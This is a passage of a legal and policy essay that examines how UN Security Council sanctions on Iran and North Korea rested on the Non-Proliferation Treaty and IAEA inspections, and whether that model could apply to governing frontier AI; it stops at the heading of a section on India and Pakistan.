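# Nonproliferation sanctions and AI: the treaty baseline and the target outside the great powers

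## How the Security Council sanctions a weapons program, and the argument about AI

United Nations sanctions are penalties short of armed force, such as trade bans, arms embargoes and asset freezes, that the UN Security Council orders states to apply to a government, a company or a person. In 2006 the Council imposed them on North Korea and then on Iran over their nuclear programs. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that look to nuclear history for lessons about governing artificial intelligence (AI). One proposal it describes, O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024), would have a group of states regulate their own frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time), share the benefits, and jointly withhold essential inputs such as advanced chips from states that stay out. This is close to a sanctions regime, but run by a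 group of states instead of the Council.

One objection to copying the nuclear sanctions model for AI is that it relied on two things that AI lacks: a treaty that nearly every state had joined, and targets outside the great powers. Assessing this objection requires some knowledge of the law, starting with who may order sanctions.

### The Council's power to bind

The United Nations Charter of 1945 gives the Security Council primary responsibility for international peace and security. Under Article 23, the Council has fifteen members. Five are permanent (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, known as the P5), and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. Article 27(3) requires nine votes in favour for a substantive decision, including the "concurring votes" of the permanent members. A vote against by any permanent member, known as a veto, therefore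 defeats a draft even if the other fourteen members support it. In the Council's practice, an abstention does not count as a veto, so a permanent member that dislikes a resolution can let it pass without endorsing it. Elected members can block a draft only collectively, because it fails if any seven of the fifteen members withhold their support.

Article 27(3) also requires a party to a dispute to "abstain from voting", but only on decisions under Chapter VI of the Charter, on the peaceful settlement of disputes, and under Article 52(3), on settlement through regional bodies. Sanctions fall under Chapter VII, where no such duty exists, so a permanent member may lawfully veto sanctions against itself or a friend. The other members cannot take away a permanent member's veto without its consent, because under Article 108 an amendment to the Charter takes effect only after all five permanent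 members have ratified it.

Under Chapter VII, the Council first determines that there is a "threat to the peace, breach of the peace, or act of aggression" (Article 39). It can then choose measures short of force under Article 41, which mentions cutting economic relations, transport, communications and diplomatic ties. Wood and Sthoeger (2022), in *The Security Council and Measures Not Involving the Use of Force*, read that list as open-ended. If the Council considers such measures inadequate, it may use force under Article 42.

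The Charter does not define a threat to the peace. In a companion chapter, *The Legal Nature of the Security Council* (2022), Wood and Sthoeger argue that the threat need not come from any particular state. Their examples are resolution 1373 of 2001, on the financing of terrorism, and resolution 1540 of 2004, on the proliferation of weapons of mass destruction. Both imposed duties on every state in response to a worldwide danger, and Wood and Sthoeger write that no state has seriously suggested that the Council adopted resolution 1373 unlawfully. In practice, whichever states sit on the Council at the time make a political judgement about whether a threat exists, and they can be lax about making it. The Council's first binding demands on Iran, in 2006, contained no explicit finding under Article 39, although Wood and Sthoeger hold that the Council should make one before it uses any Chapter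 VII power. Nothing in the Charter's text seems to prevent the Council from calling a given AI program, or dangerous AI development in general, a threat to the peace.

Once the Council has decided on measures, Article 25 obliges all UN members to "accept and carry out" the decision, and Article 2(5) forbids them to assist the target. Article 2(7), which otherwise keeps the UN out of a state's domestic affairs, makes an exception for enforcement under Chapter VII. Not every provision of a resolution is binding, and diplomats argue over the verbs. Mutalov (2025), in *UN Security Council's Waning Role in Addressing Nuclear Nonproliferation*, explains that "decides" and "demands" usually signal a legal duty, while "urges", "recommends" and "calls upon" usually do not. The United States has taken the stricter view that only "decides" or an equivalent creates a duty. Wood and Sthoeger take a looser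 view and note that the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, has accepted that "calls upon" can express a binding decision in some contexts.

Under Article 103 of the Charter, these duties prevail over conflicting obligations under other treaties. The court applied the rule in 1992, in a case about the bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie in Scotland. Libya had invoked the Montreal Convention, a treaty on crimes against civil aviation, to resist British and American demands that it hand over two suspects. The Council then ordered sanctions in resolution 748. Wood and Sthoeger recount that the court held, at a preliminary stage, that the duty to carry out that resolution prevailed over any duties under the convention. The other treaty stays in force and gives way only as far as the conflict goes. When the Council imposes sanctions, a government cannot cite a trade agreement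 as its reason for continuing to ship goods to the target.

### The nuclear treaty and its inspectors

The law described so far does not mention nuclear weapons. Nuclear cases differ because they have a treaty baseline, a rule that nearly all states have accepted in advance and that settles which programs are prohibited and how to establish a breach. That baseline is the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT), whose text the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) publishes. The General Assembly adopted its resolution on the treaty on 12 June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions, according to a note in the American Society of International Law's reprint, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1969). States began signing the treaty that July, it entered into force in 1970, and its parties extended it indefinitely in 1995. The textbook chapter *Nuclear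 Disarmament and Arms Control* counts 191 parties, with India, Israel and Pakistan among the states outside the treaty.

Under Article IX(3) of the treaty, a nuclear-weapon state is one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Every other party counts as a non-nuclear-weapon state, whatever it may have built since. The five states that qualify are also the five permanent members of the Council, an overlap that Mutalov points out. The treaty's text does not link the two kinds of status, but the states that can veto nuclear sanctions are the same ones the treaty allows to keep nuclear weapons. Any amendment to the treaty also needs the approval of every nuclear-weapon state that is a party.

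The treaty is a bargain between the two classes. Nuclear-weapon states promise in Article I not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or help a non-nuclear-weapon state get them. Non-nuclear-weapon states promise in Article II not to receive, make or otherwise acquire them, and in Article III to accept safeguards, which are the declarations, accounting and inspections used to check whether nuclear material is going into weapons. In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and know-how. Article VI obliges every party to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. Many non-nuclear-weapon states think the disarmament half of the bargain has gone badly, and *Nuclear Disarmament and Arms Control* traces the separate 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons to that discontent.

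Articles II and IV of the NPT are in tension, which matters for the comparison with AI. Article II forbids an end product, while Article IV protects most of the technology that leads to it. A uranium enrichment plant can be a lawful source of reactor fuel or a step towards a bomb, and the treaty contains no list of forbidden machines that would settle which. The rule is therefore less clear-cut than it can appear from outside the field, and it depends heavily on the inspectors.

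Those inspectors work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Each non-nuclear-weapon state has to conclude a safeguards agreement with the agency and declare its nuclear material and facilities, and the agency's staff check the declaration by accounting and inspection. If they find a discrepancy, the agency's Board of Governors can make a non-compliance finding, a formal decision that the state has breached its agreement. Under Article XII.C of the agency's statute, as Mutalov explains, such a finding obliges the Board to report the matter to the Security Council and the General Assembly. The Board deliberately left the term "non-compliance" out of a resolution on North Korea in February 1993, hoping to avoid an escalation. The report gives the Council a technical body's judgement but does not oblige it to act.

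A state may also leave the treaty under Article X if it "decides that extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give the other parties and the Security Council three months' notice, with a statement of the events. Mutalov reports that lawyers disagree about whether the words "if it decides" leave the judgement to the departing state alone or allow other parties and the Council to question it. North Korea has made this a practical question. The notice period at least gives the Council time to react before the state's treaty duties end.

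### The argument in five steps

With that law in place, the objection to using nuclear sanctions as a model for AI can be set out in order:

1. The sanctions on Iran and North Korea depended on a treaty baseline.
2. They depended on outlier targets: states with no veto, with no permanent member willing to veto on their behalf, and with economies that others could pressure at bearable cost.
3. AI has no such baseline.
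4. The leading AI developers have their base in states that are permanent members of the Council.
5. So the model does not transfer to AI.

The argument combines nonproliferation law with writing on AI governance, and different people hold different parts of it. Mutalov describes the Council as taking up, from the Iraq crisis of 1990–91 onwards, an enforcement role that weapons treaties provide for, which is close to step 1. He also blames present political strains for the Council's difficulty in dealing with proliferation, which bears on step 2. Hatz summarises Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), who hold that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a common interest in stopping the further spread of nuclear weapons. They expect no similar basis for an AI agreement until the major powers share some understanding of what "AI stability" would be,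 which is a reason to think step 3 will stay true for a while. Other critics in her review stress that AI is a general-purpose technology, that outsiders have trouble detecting it, and that private companies develop much of it.

Hatz does not accept that the differences between nuclear weapons and AI make the comparison useless. She thinks it is worth learning that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. The first four steps also do not establish step 5, because they do not show that nothing else could replace the missing treaty or get round the veto. Step 4 concerns the leading developers, but a dangerous program could also start in a state that has no veto and no protector. For such a state, the argument would have to rest on the missing treaty alone.

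### Two readings of "depended"

Steps 1 and 2 both rely on the word "depended", which can mean either that the Council could not otherwise have acted lawfully, or that in practice it would not otherwise have agreed to act or persuaded states to follow.

As a claim about law, step 1 is very probably false, because Article 39 requires a threat to the peace but not a broken treaty. In *Dionysian Disarmament*, Fry (2008) reviewed the Council's resolutions on weapons of mass destruction and found five ways it imposes arms obligations. From most to least coercive, the Council has required states to join arms treaties, to obey treaty provisions that did not yet bind them, to obey provisions it had modified, and to meet obligations found in no treaty, and it has reminded them of duties they already had. Only the last of these rests wholly on a prior commitment by the target.

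In its 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States*, the International Court of Justice declared that international law limits a sovereign state's armaments only where the state has accepted the limits "by treaty or otherwise", and many scholars have concluded that the Council cannot impose disarmament without express consent. Fry replies that members gave their consent when they joined the UN and agreed in Article 25 to carry out the Council's decisions. His argument seems stronger, because the court was describing general international law in a case that involved no Chapter VII order to disarm, and the words "or otherwise" leave room for consent given through the Charter.

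Step 1 is far more plausible as a claim about politics. A treaty gives diplomats a standard they don't have to invent during a crisis, and an agency to find the facts. It also makes the complaint more than one rival's accusation against another. The Council recognised in resolution 1887 (2009) that non-compliance with the NPT may be a threat to the peace. Wood and Sthoeger, who broadly defend the Council's legal powers, still warn that if it uses its power forcefully without good reason, states "may simply cease to comply", whatever their obligations. Fry has a similar worry about a Council that relies on coercion without regard to existing norms.

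Political necessity is much harder to prove, though, because it depends on what governments would have done without the treaty. Fry concedes that the cases are too few to show a definite pattern and that his method cannot establish cause and effect in practice. If the NPT made agreement easier but was not indispensable, the lack of a similar treaty for AI would make sanctions harder to get, but it would not rule out transferring the model.

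Step 2 is different. If the target is itself a permanent member, the obstacle is legal and complete, because Article 27(3) requires that member's concurrence in the decision. If the target only has a patron, meaning a permanent member that shields it, the obstacle is political, since the patron is free to change its mind and sometimes does so in exchange for concessions. Economic weakness, the remaining part of the definition, affects whether the sanctions hurt but not whether the Council may act.

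### Adoption, implementation and effect

People who say that sanctions "worked" may mean that the Council adopted them, that states implemented them, or that the target changed its conduct. One can easily happen without another. For example, the Council adopted round after round of sanctions against North Korea, which went on testing weapons.

Implementation is the least visible of the three, and the Council has little direct control over it. The Council never received the armed forces that Article 43 provided for, as Fry notes, so it relies on national governments to search cargo, freeze accounts and refuse licences. If a state loses money by doing so, Article 50 gives it only the right to consult the Council about its problems. Courts can also obstruct implementation. Wood and Sthoeger describe how people on a UN sanctions list challenged the European regulations that froze their assets,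 and the EU's top court reviewed those regulations under EU law alone, regardless of any priority Article 103 might give to obligations under the UN Charter.

If step 4 is right, a permanent member that chooses to protect an AI developer in its territory can block Council sanctions at adoption, so questions about customs checks never come up. The Council could still vote without a treaty baseline, but officials would find the resolution harder to implement. Article III of the NPT already allowed exporters to send certain nuclear material and equipment to non-nuclear-weapon states only under safeguards, so governments had a category of controlled goods before the Council imposed sanctions. For AI, the resolution itself would have to specify which chips, models or services to block, in wording that at least nine Council members would vote for and no permanent member would veto.

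## What the nuclear treaty supplied to the case against Iran

Iran signed the NPT on 1 July 1968, the day it opened for signature, and remained a party throughout its dispute with the Security Council from 2006 to 2015. North Korea's membership was in doubt by the time the Council sanctioned it, so Iran is the better case for finding out how much a sanctions regime owes to a treaty baseline. Such a baseline could do five jobs:

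1. Trigger the case, by obliging an international body to report a breach.
2. Supply evidence that inspectors have checked for themselves.
3. Mark the scope of the forbidden activity.
4. Give states that have no quarrel with the target a reason to support sanctions.
5. Provide a condition for lifting them.

### From an exile group's allegation to the Council

In 2002 the National Council of Resistance, an Iranian opposition group in exile, alleged that Iran was building an undeclared uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water reactor at Arak. Both types of facility can serve either a civilian or a weapons program. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, to a few per cent for most reactor fuel and to around 90 per cent for a bomb. A heavy-water reactor produces plutonium, which a state can separate from the used fuel by chemical reprocessing.

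Building the plants did not in itself prove a breach. As Mutalov explains, Iran had to tell the IAEA about a facility 180 days before bringing nuclear material into it. The inspectors therefore needed to know whether Iran had already used undeclared uranium.

Inspectors uncovered Iran's undeclared nuclear work mostly by accounting for material and taking swabs, according to the IAEA director general's report to the agency's Board, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003). In 1991 Iran had imported cylinders of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich, and 1.9 kilograms of it was missing. Iranian officials blamed leaking valves. The agency's experts disputed this, and swabs from the Kalaye Electric Company, a workshop in Tehran, revealed particles of enriched uranium that did not match anything in Iran's declared stock. In October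 2003 Iran acknowledged that it had used the missing gas to test centrifuges at the workshop. Iran had also denied making uranium tetrafluoride, an intermediate compound, until a laboratory found traces of it in waste.

By that November Iran had admitted to 18 years of centrifuge work, 12 years of laser enrichment work, and the separation of a small amount of plutonium. The director general concluded that Iran had breached its safeguards agreement through a policy of concealment, but he also wrote that there was "no evidence" to date connecting the undeclared work to a weapons program. Iranian officials had attributed the highly enriched particles to contamination on imported centrifuge parts, and some later evidence supported them. Mutalov reports that Pakistan, where the parts came from and which was outside the NPT, later volunteered samples from its own laboratory, and the particles were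 identical.

The Board could have found Iran non-compliant on these facts in November 2003, but it chose a softer text. The Arms Control Association, a research group in Washington, reports in *Iran Slapped for Clandestine Nuclear Activities* that the United States worked with other Board members on language that conveyed a violation. The resolution noted "breaches" and provided for an immediate meeting if further serious failures came to light. According to Mutalov, Director General Mohamed ElBaradei also preferred words such as "breach" because they did not force the Board to refer Iran to the Council.

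The delay allowed time for diplomacy. Under agreements with France, Germany and the United Kingdom in October 2003 and November 2004, Iran suspended enrichment during talks, and by March 2005 the Board had dropped Iran from its agenda. In August the three European countries presented an offer that would have amounted to a ban on making nuclear fuel. Mutalov calls the offer vague about Iran's rewards and detailed about its obligations. Iran rejected it and restarted uranium conversion, the chemical step before enrichment.

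The IAEA Board's resolution of 24 September 2005, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2005), found that Iran's failures constituted non-compliance under Article XII.C of the agency's statute. It passed by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions. For evidence, the Board pointed to the report of November 2003, and it noted good progress in correcting the breaches. The main change since 2003 was that Iran had partly ended its suspension, which the Board described as "voluntary" and not legally binding. Governments therefore chose when to make the finding that the statute allowed.

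Even then, the Board put off the report to the Security Council that its finding called for. On 4 February 2006, it voted 27 to 3, with 5 abstentions, to send one. Dawn's *IAEA votes for taking Iran issue to UNSC* (2006) adds that the Council was to consider no action until the agency delivered another report in March.

### The votes, and the states in the middle

The Council began with a presidential statement in March 2006, which had no binding force, and then adopted five main resolutions over four years.

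| Resolution | Date | Vote | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1696 | 31 July 2006 | 14–1 (Qatar against) | Demand that Iran suspend enrichment and reprocessing within a month |
| 1737 | 23 December 2006 | 15–0 | Ban on nuclear and missile trade; asset freezes |
| 1747 | 24 March 2007 | 15–0 | Ban on Iranian arms exports; more names on the list |
| 1803 | 3 March 2008 | 14–0 (Indonesia abstaining) | Travel bans; call for inspection of certain cargo |
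| 1929 | 9 June 2010 | 12–2 (Brazil and Turkey against, Lebanon abstaining) | Ban on selling Iran major weapons; limits on missile work; a panel of experts |

Iran hoped for support from its fellow members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing states that stayed out of the Cold War blocs. The Iranian Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2005) reasonably argued that the Board's split vote in September 2005 showed "the absence of international consensus". The Arms Control Association noted at the time that the Board usually adopts such resolutions by consensus, and the abstainers included Brazil, Nigeria and South Africa as well as China and Russia.

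The coalition was broader five months later. Brazil, India and Egypt voted to report Iran to the Council, as did China and Russia, which had abstained the first time. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, winning over China and Russia was a major aim of American and European diplomacy that winter. Cuba, Syria and Venezuela voted against, and South Africa and Algeria abstained, as they had before.

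The United Nations' meeting record, *Security Council Imposes Sanctions on Iran for Failure to Halt Uranium Enrichment* (2006), records that several elected members of the Council cited the NPT in explaining their support for resolution 1737. Tanzania's ambassador called Iran a traditional friend but said he expected all NPT members to uphold their obligations. In July, Qatar had asked for more time for diplomacy and then cast the only vote against resolution 1696. In December, its ambassador voted for resolution 1737 and described compliance with the NPT by all states as a matter of principle.

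These speeches show how governments justified their votes, which may not be why they cast them. They suggest that the treaty gave a government friendly to Iran a way to explain its vote other than as siding with Washington. The same governments also wanted assurances about Iran's treaty rights. Argentina's ambassador said he supported the text because it reaffirmed the right to peaceful nuclear energy, and Tanzania's said the resolution did not seek to constrain that right.

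By 2010 the majority had shrunk, although the treaty was the same and the finding of non-compliance still stood. Brazil and Turkey had persuaded Iran in May to send part of its low-enriched uranium abroad in exchange for reactor fuel, and they voted against resolution 1929 three weeks later. They evidently thought diplomacy still had a chance. The treaty could not settle that question, so it contributed to the legitimacy of sanctions without guaranteeing it.

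In December 2006, Iran's ambassador, Javad Zarif, used the treaty to argue against the sponsors. He complained that the Council was punishing an NPT member that had accepted more than 2,000 person-days of inspection, while leaving alone Israel, which had never joined. A similar complaint could be made about India's vote for the non-compliance finding, since India had built nuclear weapons outside the treaty. When a system binds only its members, joining it can help expose a state to sanctions.

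### Resolution 1737, part by part

The first resolution to impose sanctions on Iran had six parts. Anyone drafting sanctions against any other technology would need an equivalent of each.

| Slot | What the Council put in it | Where the content came from |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Concern about the "proliferation risks" of Iran's program and about its failure to comply with resolution 1696 and the IAEA Board's requirements | Mainly IAEA reports |
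| Demand | Suspend enrichment, reprocessing and heavy-water projects; give inspectors the access they request | An IAEA Board request that the Council made binding |
| Prohibited items | Listed nuclear and missile goods, other goods that would contribute to the same work, and related services and finance | Exporters' existing control lists, plus each state's judgement |
| Designated persons and entities | 10 entities and 12 people, subject to asset freezes and reporting of their travel | The Council, in part from IAEA reports |
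| Committee | All 15 Council members, with power to grant exemptions and add names or goods | The Council |
| Exit condition | Suspend the sanctions while Iran suspends the listed work; end them on full compliance | The Council, relying on the IAEA to verify |

The Council's legal finding was thin. As in resolution 1696, the Council did not expressly determine that there was a threat to the peace, although it acted under Article 41 of the Charter. It relied instead on the inspectors, particularly on the agency's inability to conclude that Iran had no undeclared nuclear material. This placed much of the burden of proof on Iran. An inspector can confirm that a declared cylinder is in place, but proving that a large country has no hidden cylinders takes far more access than the basic safeguards agreement provides.

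In its demand, the Council "decides" that Iran shall suspend the sensitive work and shall give the agency access, but it only "calls upon" Iran to ratify the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that gives inspectors wider access. According to the United Nations' summary of the debate, the American representative described ratification as a requirement, although his own government usually reads "calls upon" as nonbinding.

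The Council used existing lists to define the prohibited items. The nuclear lists came from the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting states, and a similar list covered missiles. States had to block the most sensitive goods outright. They had to block dual-use goods, which have both civilian and nuclear uses, only if they judged that an item would contribute to the forbidden work. The same test applied to unlisted items, so whether a firm could sell Iran an unlisted pump depended on its own government's judgment.

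The Council also made an exception for light-water reactors and their low-enriched fuel. Russia, a permanent member, was building such a reactor at Bushehr in Iran. Its ambassador told the Council that cooperation with Iran in unrestricted areas should not fall under the resolution's terms. The exception had a technical basis, because light-water reactors are less suited to making weapons material, but it also protected Russia's contract.

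The annex named the people and organisations whose assets states had to freeze. They included the Atomic Energy Organisation of Iran, the head of the pilot enrichment plant at Natanz and the commander of the Revolutionary Guard. The drafters noted that IAEA reports had identified two of the firms as part of the centrifuge program. Safeguards inspections could not have identified the missile organisations and officers in the same way, since the NPT does not regulate missiles. States had to notify the committee when the listed people arrived, but did not yet have to bar them from entry.

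The committee had to report to the Council at least every 90 days, and every state had 60 days to tell the committee what steps it had taken. Sanctions committees work by consensus, so a single member could stop the committee from adding a name or granting an exemption.

The sanctions could be lifted in two stages. To allow for negotiations, the Council promised to suspend them for as long as Iran suspended enrichment and reprocessing, as verified by the IAEA. It would end them once it determined that Iran had fully complied with the resolutions and met the requirements of the IAEA Board, as confirmed by the Board. China's ambassador stressed that the measures were "limited and reversible", but the reversal was not automatic. The Council would presumably have had to adopt another resolution to grant relief, and any permanent member could have vetoed it.

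### A right to enrich and an order to stop

The Iran sanctions are hard to treat as enforcement of the NPT, mainly because the NPT does not forbid enrichment. Iran relied throughout on Article IV, and the states negotiating with Iran did not deny that it applied. In 2006 they offered to reaffirm Iran's "inalienable right" under Article IV and help it build new light-water reactors if it suspended enrichment and reprocessing, according to the Acronym Institute's copy of the offer.

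Iran's legal duty to suspend came from the UN Security Council, which said in resolution 1696 that it was acting "in order to make mandatory the suspension required by the IAEA". The word "required" exaggerates, because the IAEA's Board had only requested the suspension and had itself called it voluntary in 2005. Until the Council voted in July 2006, Iran's commitment to suspend was not legally binding.

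The treaty itself gave weak support to the Council's 2006 order to suspend. The right in Article IV covers only activities "in conformity with Articles I and II", so a state that is trying to make a nuclear weapon, in breach of Article II, cannot claim it. But the Board had found that Iran breached its safeguards agreement, which falls under Article III, and the text of Article IV did not make the right depend on Article III. The Board had not found a weapons program. The agency did not conclude until December 2015 that Iran had run a coordinated effort, before the end of 2003, on work relevant to a nuclear explosive device. That finding would have given the Council a much better argument from Article II.

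Zarif told the Council that Iran faced sanctions because it had refused an "unlawful demand". He accused the sponsors of rewriting treaties to suit themselves and then imposing the new reading by resolution. In later notes to the IAEA, Iran claimed more directly that the Board had acted beyond its powers and that the Council's resolutions were illegal. Iran can cite the UN Charter in support. Members agree in Article 25 to carry out the Council's decisions "in accordance with the present Charter", and Article 24(2) obliges the Council to act in line with the UN's purposes and principles. If a decision breaks those limits, members arguably have no duty to obey it, and Article 103 cannot give it priority over a treaty.

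Daniel Joyner, an American professor of international law, makes a similar legal criticism, most fully in his book *Iran's Nuclear Program and International Law* (2016). He treats Article IV as a full legal right that other states and international bodies must respect, and questions the legality of Council demands that override it. He also argues that the IAEA judged Iran by the wrong standard. In his reading, the safeguards agreement requires the agency to check that declared nuclear material has not gone into weapons, but gives it little authority to look for undeclared activity.

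Joyner's complaint about the agency has some support in the agency's own words. In its September 2005 resolution, the IAEA Board quoted the director general's statement that the agency's legal authority to pursue possible weapons-related work "is limited". The Board also rested part of its case on an "absence of confidence" that Iran's program was peaceful, which is a looser test than a breach of a rule. A flawed referral would have weakened the case in the eyes of other governments, but it would not have made the Council's orders void, because the Council does not need a referral to act under Article 39.

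His argument about Article IV is harder to dismiss, but the reply to it seems stronger. Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, Iran's duty to carry out a valid Council decision prevails over its rights under the NPT, much as the International Court of Justice provisionally held for Libya in the Lockerbie case. Article 1 of the Charter applies "the principles of justice and international law" to the peaceful settlement of disputes, not to collective measures against threats to the peace. The drafters therefore seem to have left the Council room to restrict a state's existing rights for security reasons.

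The Council could also argue, more modestly, that Iran kept its right to enrich and merely had to refrain from using it for a while. In resolution 1696 the Council acted under Article 40, which covers provisional measures "without prejudice to the rights, claims, or position of the parties". The drafters of resolution 1737 moved to Article 41 but still wrote "suspend". This argument weakened over the more than nine years that the order stood, and Zarif had warned at the outset that its sponsors meant to prolong the suspension indefinitely.

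Fry sees such cases as part of a wider trend in which the Council has gone from acting against breaches of the peace to also acting against states simply for having certain weapons. The Council went further with Iran, which had no nuclear weapon, by sanctioning it for refusing to temporarily give up the means of making nuclear material. No international court ever ruled on whether the Council had gone too far.

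### How the sanctions ended

Iran kept enriching uranium, so it did not meet the exit condition in resolution 1737, and the sanctions grew. They ended instead through a negotiated deal. Iran and six powers (China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) reached an interim agreement in November 2013 and a full one, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, in July 2015. For fifteen years, the full agreement limited Iran to enriching uranium up to 3.67 per cent, well short of weapons grade, and to keeping 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. The Council unanimously endorsed the deal in resolution 2231 on 20 July 2015.

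The earlier sanctions resolutions lapsed on 16 January 2016, when the IAEA reported that Iran had taken the agreed first steps. Some limits on arms and missiles continued for several years, though, and a procedure known as snapback allowed the old sanctions to return. The negotiators had replaced the Council's original condition, no enrichment, with a limit on enrichment. They could do this without permitting a breach of the NPT because the treaty had never banned enrichment.

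The IAEA was essential to both versions of the exit. States that did not trust Iran were unlikely to lift sanctions on its word, and Iran had no reason to accept the judgment of American intelligence. In 2006 Zarif had mocked American estimates, pointing out that the CIA predicted in 1992 that Iran could have a bomb by 2000, and that the same agencies now said it would not have one before 2015. He could not dismiss the inspectors' findings as easily, because Iran had admitted to many of them.

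### Which jobs belonged to the treaty

The treaty and its inspectors triggered the case against Iran and supplied the evidence, though governments influenced the timing. Without safeguards, the 2002 allegation would have remained one side's word against the other's, and the missing gas would have broken no rule.

The Council decided which activities were forbidden. It made the Board's request for a suspension legally binding and added lists drawn up by exporters. The NPT made this harder to justify, since Iran could cite Article IV and the Council's defenders needed Article 103 of the UN Charter to answer it. The Council also set, and later replaced, the condition for lifting sanctions, while the IAEA assessed whether Iran had met it. The treaty helped make the sanctions legitimate to non-aligned states by giving them a rule to defend, but the Council had to keep persuading them that its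 particular sanctions were a reasonable way to defend it.

The claim that the Iran sanctions depended on a treaty baseline is about half right. The Council could forbid enrichment without a prior ban, but it would have struggled far more to make its case without an agency that had the right to enter the country, count the uranium and report what was missing.

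## Council action where no treaty applied or its force was disputed

Iran never tried to leave the NPT. North Korea announced its withdrawal twice, and lawyers still disagreed about whether it was a party when the Council sanctioned it in 2006. India and Pakistan had never joined. If the Council needs a treaty baseline before it can act, it should have been unable to act on North Korea, India or Pakistan.

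### North Korea's two withdrawals

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but took another six years to agree on safeguards, which the treaty requires within 18 months. Mutalov recounts that when inspectors checked its first declaration in 1992, they found that it omitted facilities and that its plutonium figures were inconsistent. North Korea refused them a "special inspection", and on 12 March 1993 it gave notice of withdrawal under Article X.

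The "extraordinary events" North Korea named were military exercises by the United States and South Korea and an IAEA Board resolution that it considered unjust. Mutalov rejects both reasons. He argues that the exercises had nothing to do with the treaty's subject, especially after the United States pulled its nuclear weapons out of South Korea in late 1991, and that North Korea should have raised its complaint about the IAEA in talks with the agency.

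Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, the treaty's depositaries, also challenged North Korea's reasons for withdrawing, but the Council as a body did not. In resolution 825 it only called upon North Korea to honour its obligations. Fry cites a suggestion that some permanent members did not want to set a precedent for questioning a withdrawal, in case they later wanted to leave a treaty themselves.

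A day before the three months ran out, North Korea suspended its withdrawal to allow talks with the United States. Under the Agreed Framework of 1994, it froze its plutonium production in exchange for fuel oil and two reactors of a type less suited to making weapons material. The deal broke down after American officials said North Korea had a secret enrichment program. In January 2003, North Korea declared its withdrawal effective immediately, since 89 days of the notice period had already run in 1993.

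Most legal experts disagreed, according to Mutalov, because good faith requires a reasonable period of notice. Fry is more sympathetic to North Korea and complains that its critics look at the 2003 announcement in isolation, forgetting that the earlier notice was only suspended. The critics seem to have the better argument. If a state could suspend its notice after 89 days and let the last day run a decade later, other states would have no time to react.

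This dispute has limited importance because, even if the three months began again in January 2003, they had ended by that April, more than three years before the first sanctions. Anyone who argued in 2006 that the treaty still bound North Korea had to show that its reasons for leaving were inadequate, and Article X is unclear about who judges that. Other states never formally accepted the withdrawal, and no authority settled the matter. *Nuclear Disarmament and Arms Control* lists North Korea among the states outside the NPT, although the chapter's total of 191 parties seems to include it.

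### How the Council avoided the question

After the 2003 announcement, the Council expressed concern but imposed no sanctions, which left room for talks among North Korea, South Korea, China, Japan, Russia and the United States. In a joint statement of September 2005, North Korea promised to abandon its nuclear weapons and existing nuclear programs and return to the NPT. The statement was a political commitment, not a treaty, and had little effect.

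In July 2006 North Korea launched several ballistic missiles, and Japan, then an elected member, brought the matter to the Council. In resolution 1695 the Council deplored North Korea's "announcement of withdrawal" and strongly urged it to "return" to the treaty. The word "announcement" suggests North Korea might not have left, while "return" suggests it had. The Council also demanded that North Korea suspend its ballistic missile activities and told other states to be careful about what they sold it. Mutalov writes that Russia and China insisted on leaving out any mention of Chapter VII because they feared the United States would treat it as permission for its own economic or military action. Diplomats and legal scholars have nonetheless read the resolution as binding.

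North Korea tested a nuclear device on 9 October 2006, and five days later the Council adopted resolution 1718, this time under Chapter VII. It demanded that North Korea retract its withdrawal announcement and return to the NPT. It also decided that North Korea "shall act strictly in accordance with the obligations applicable to parties". This wording made the treaty's rules binding on North Korea under the Charter, whether or not it was still a party to the treaty.

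Fry reads the resolution as a concession by the Council that North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT had succeeded. The text need not mean that, since a government can retract an announcement that never had legal effect. Fry argues more convincingly that the Council asked for more than the NPT does. A state can withdraw from the treaty but not from a Council resolution. The Council also ordered North Korea to abandon its "existing nuclear programmes" as well as its weapons, which on its face covers the peaceful nuclear energy that Article IV protects. That phrase closely follows the 2005 joint statement, so the drafters were partly holding North Korea to its own promise. But in the same statement, North Korea had claimed a right to peaceful nuclear energy, and the other five governments had said they respected its position.

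The Council had less existing law to support its order on missiles, because no treaty or rule of customary law forbids a state to build or test them. The closest instrument is the Hague Code of Conduct of 2002, a voluntary arrangement that North Korea has not joined, whose members promise "maximum restraint" and advance notice of ballistic missile launches. In resolution 1695 the Council could cite a moratorium on launches that North Korea had once declared, but a state can ordinarily end a moratorium when it likes. In resolution 1718 the Council made the suspension binding. In resolution 1874 (2009) it went further and demanded an end to all launches using ballistic missile technology, a description that also covers satellite rockets.

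The sanctions began narrowly. In 2006 the Council banned trade in major weapons, barred sales of luxury goods such as yachts and jewellery, and set up a committee to supervise the measures. In 2009 it provided for the inspection of suspect ships and banned financial services linked to North Korea's weapons programs, and it tightened the financial rules in 2013. After further tests in 2016 and 2017 it went after the economy as a whole. By the end of 2017 the Council had banned exports of coal, iron, seafood and textiles, capped imports of refined oil, and ordered states to send North Korean workers home. North Korea has never complied with the order to disarm. (The permanent members later split over enforcing these measures.)

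### Two countries that had never joined

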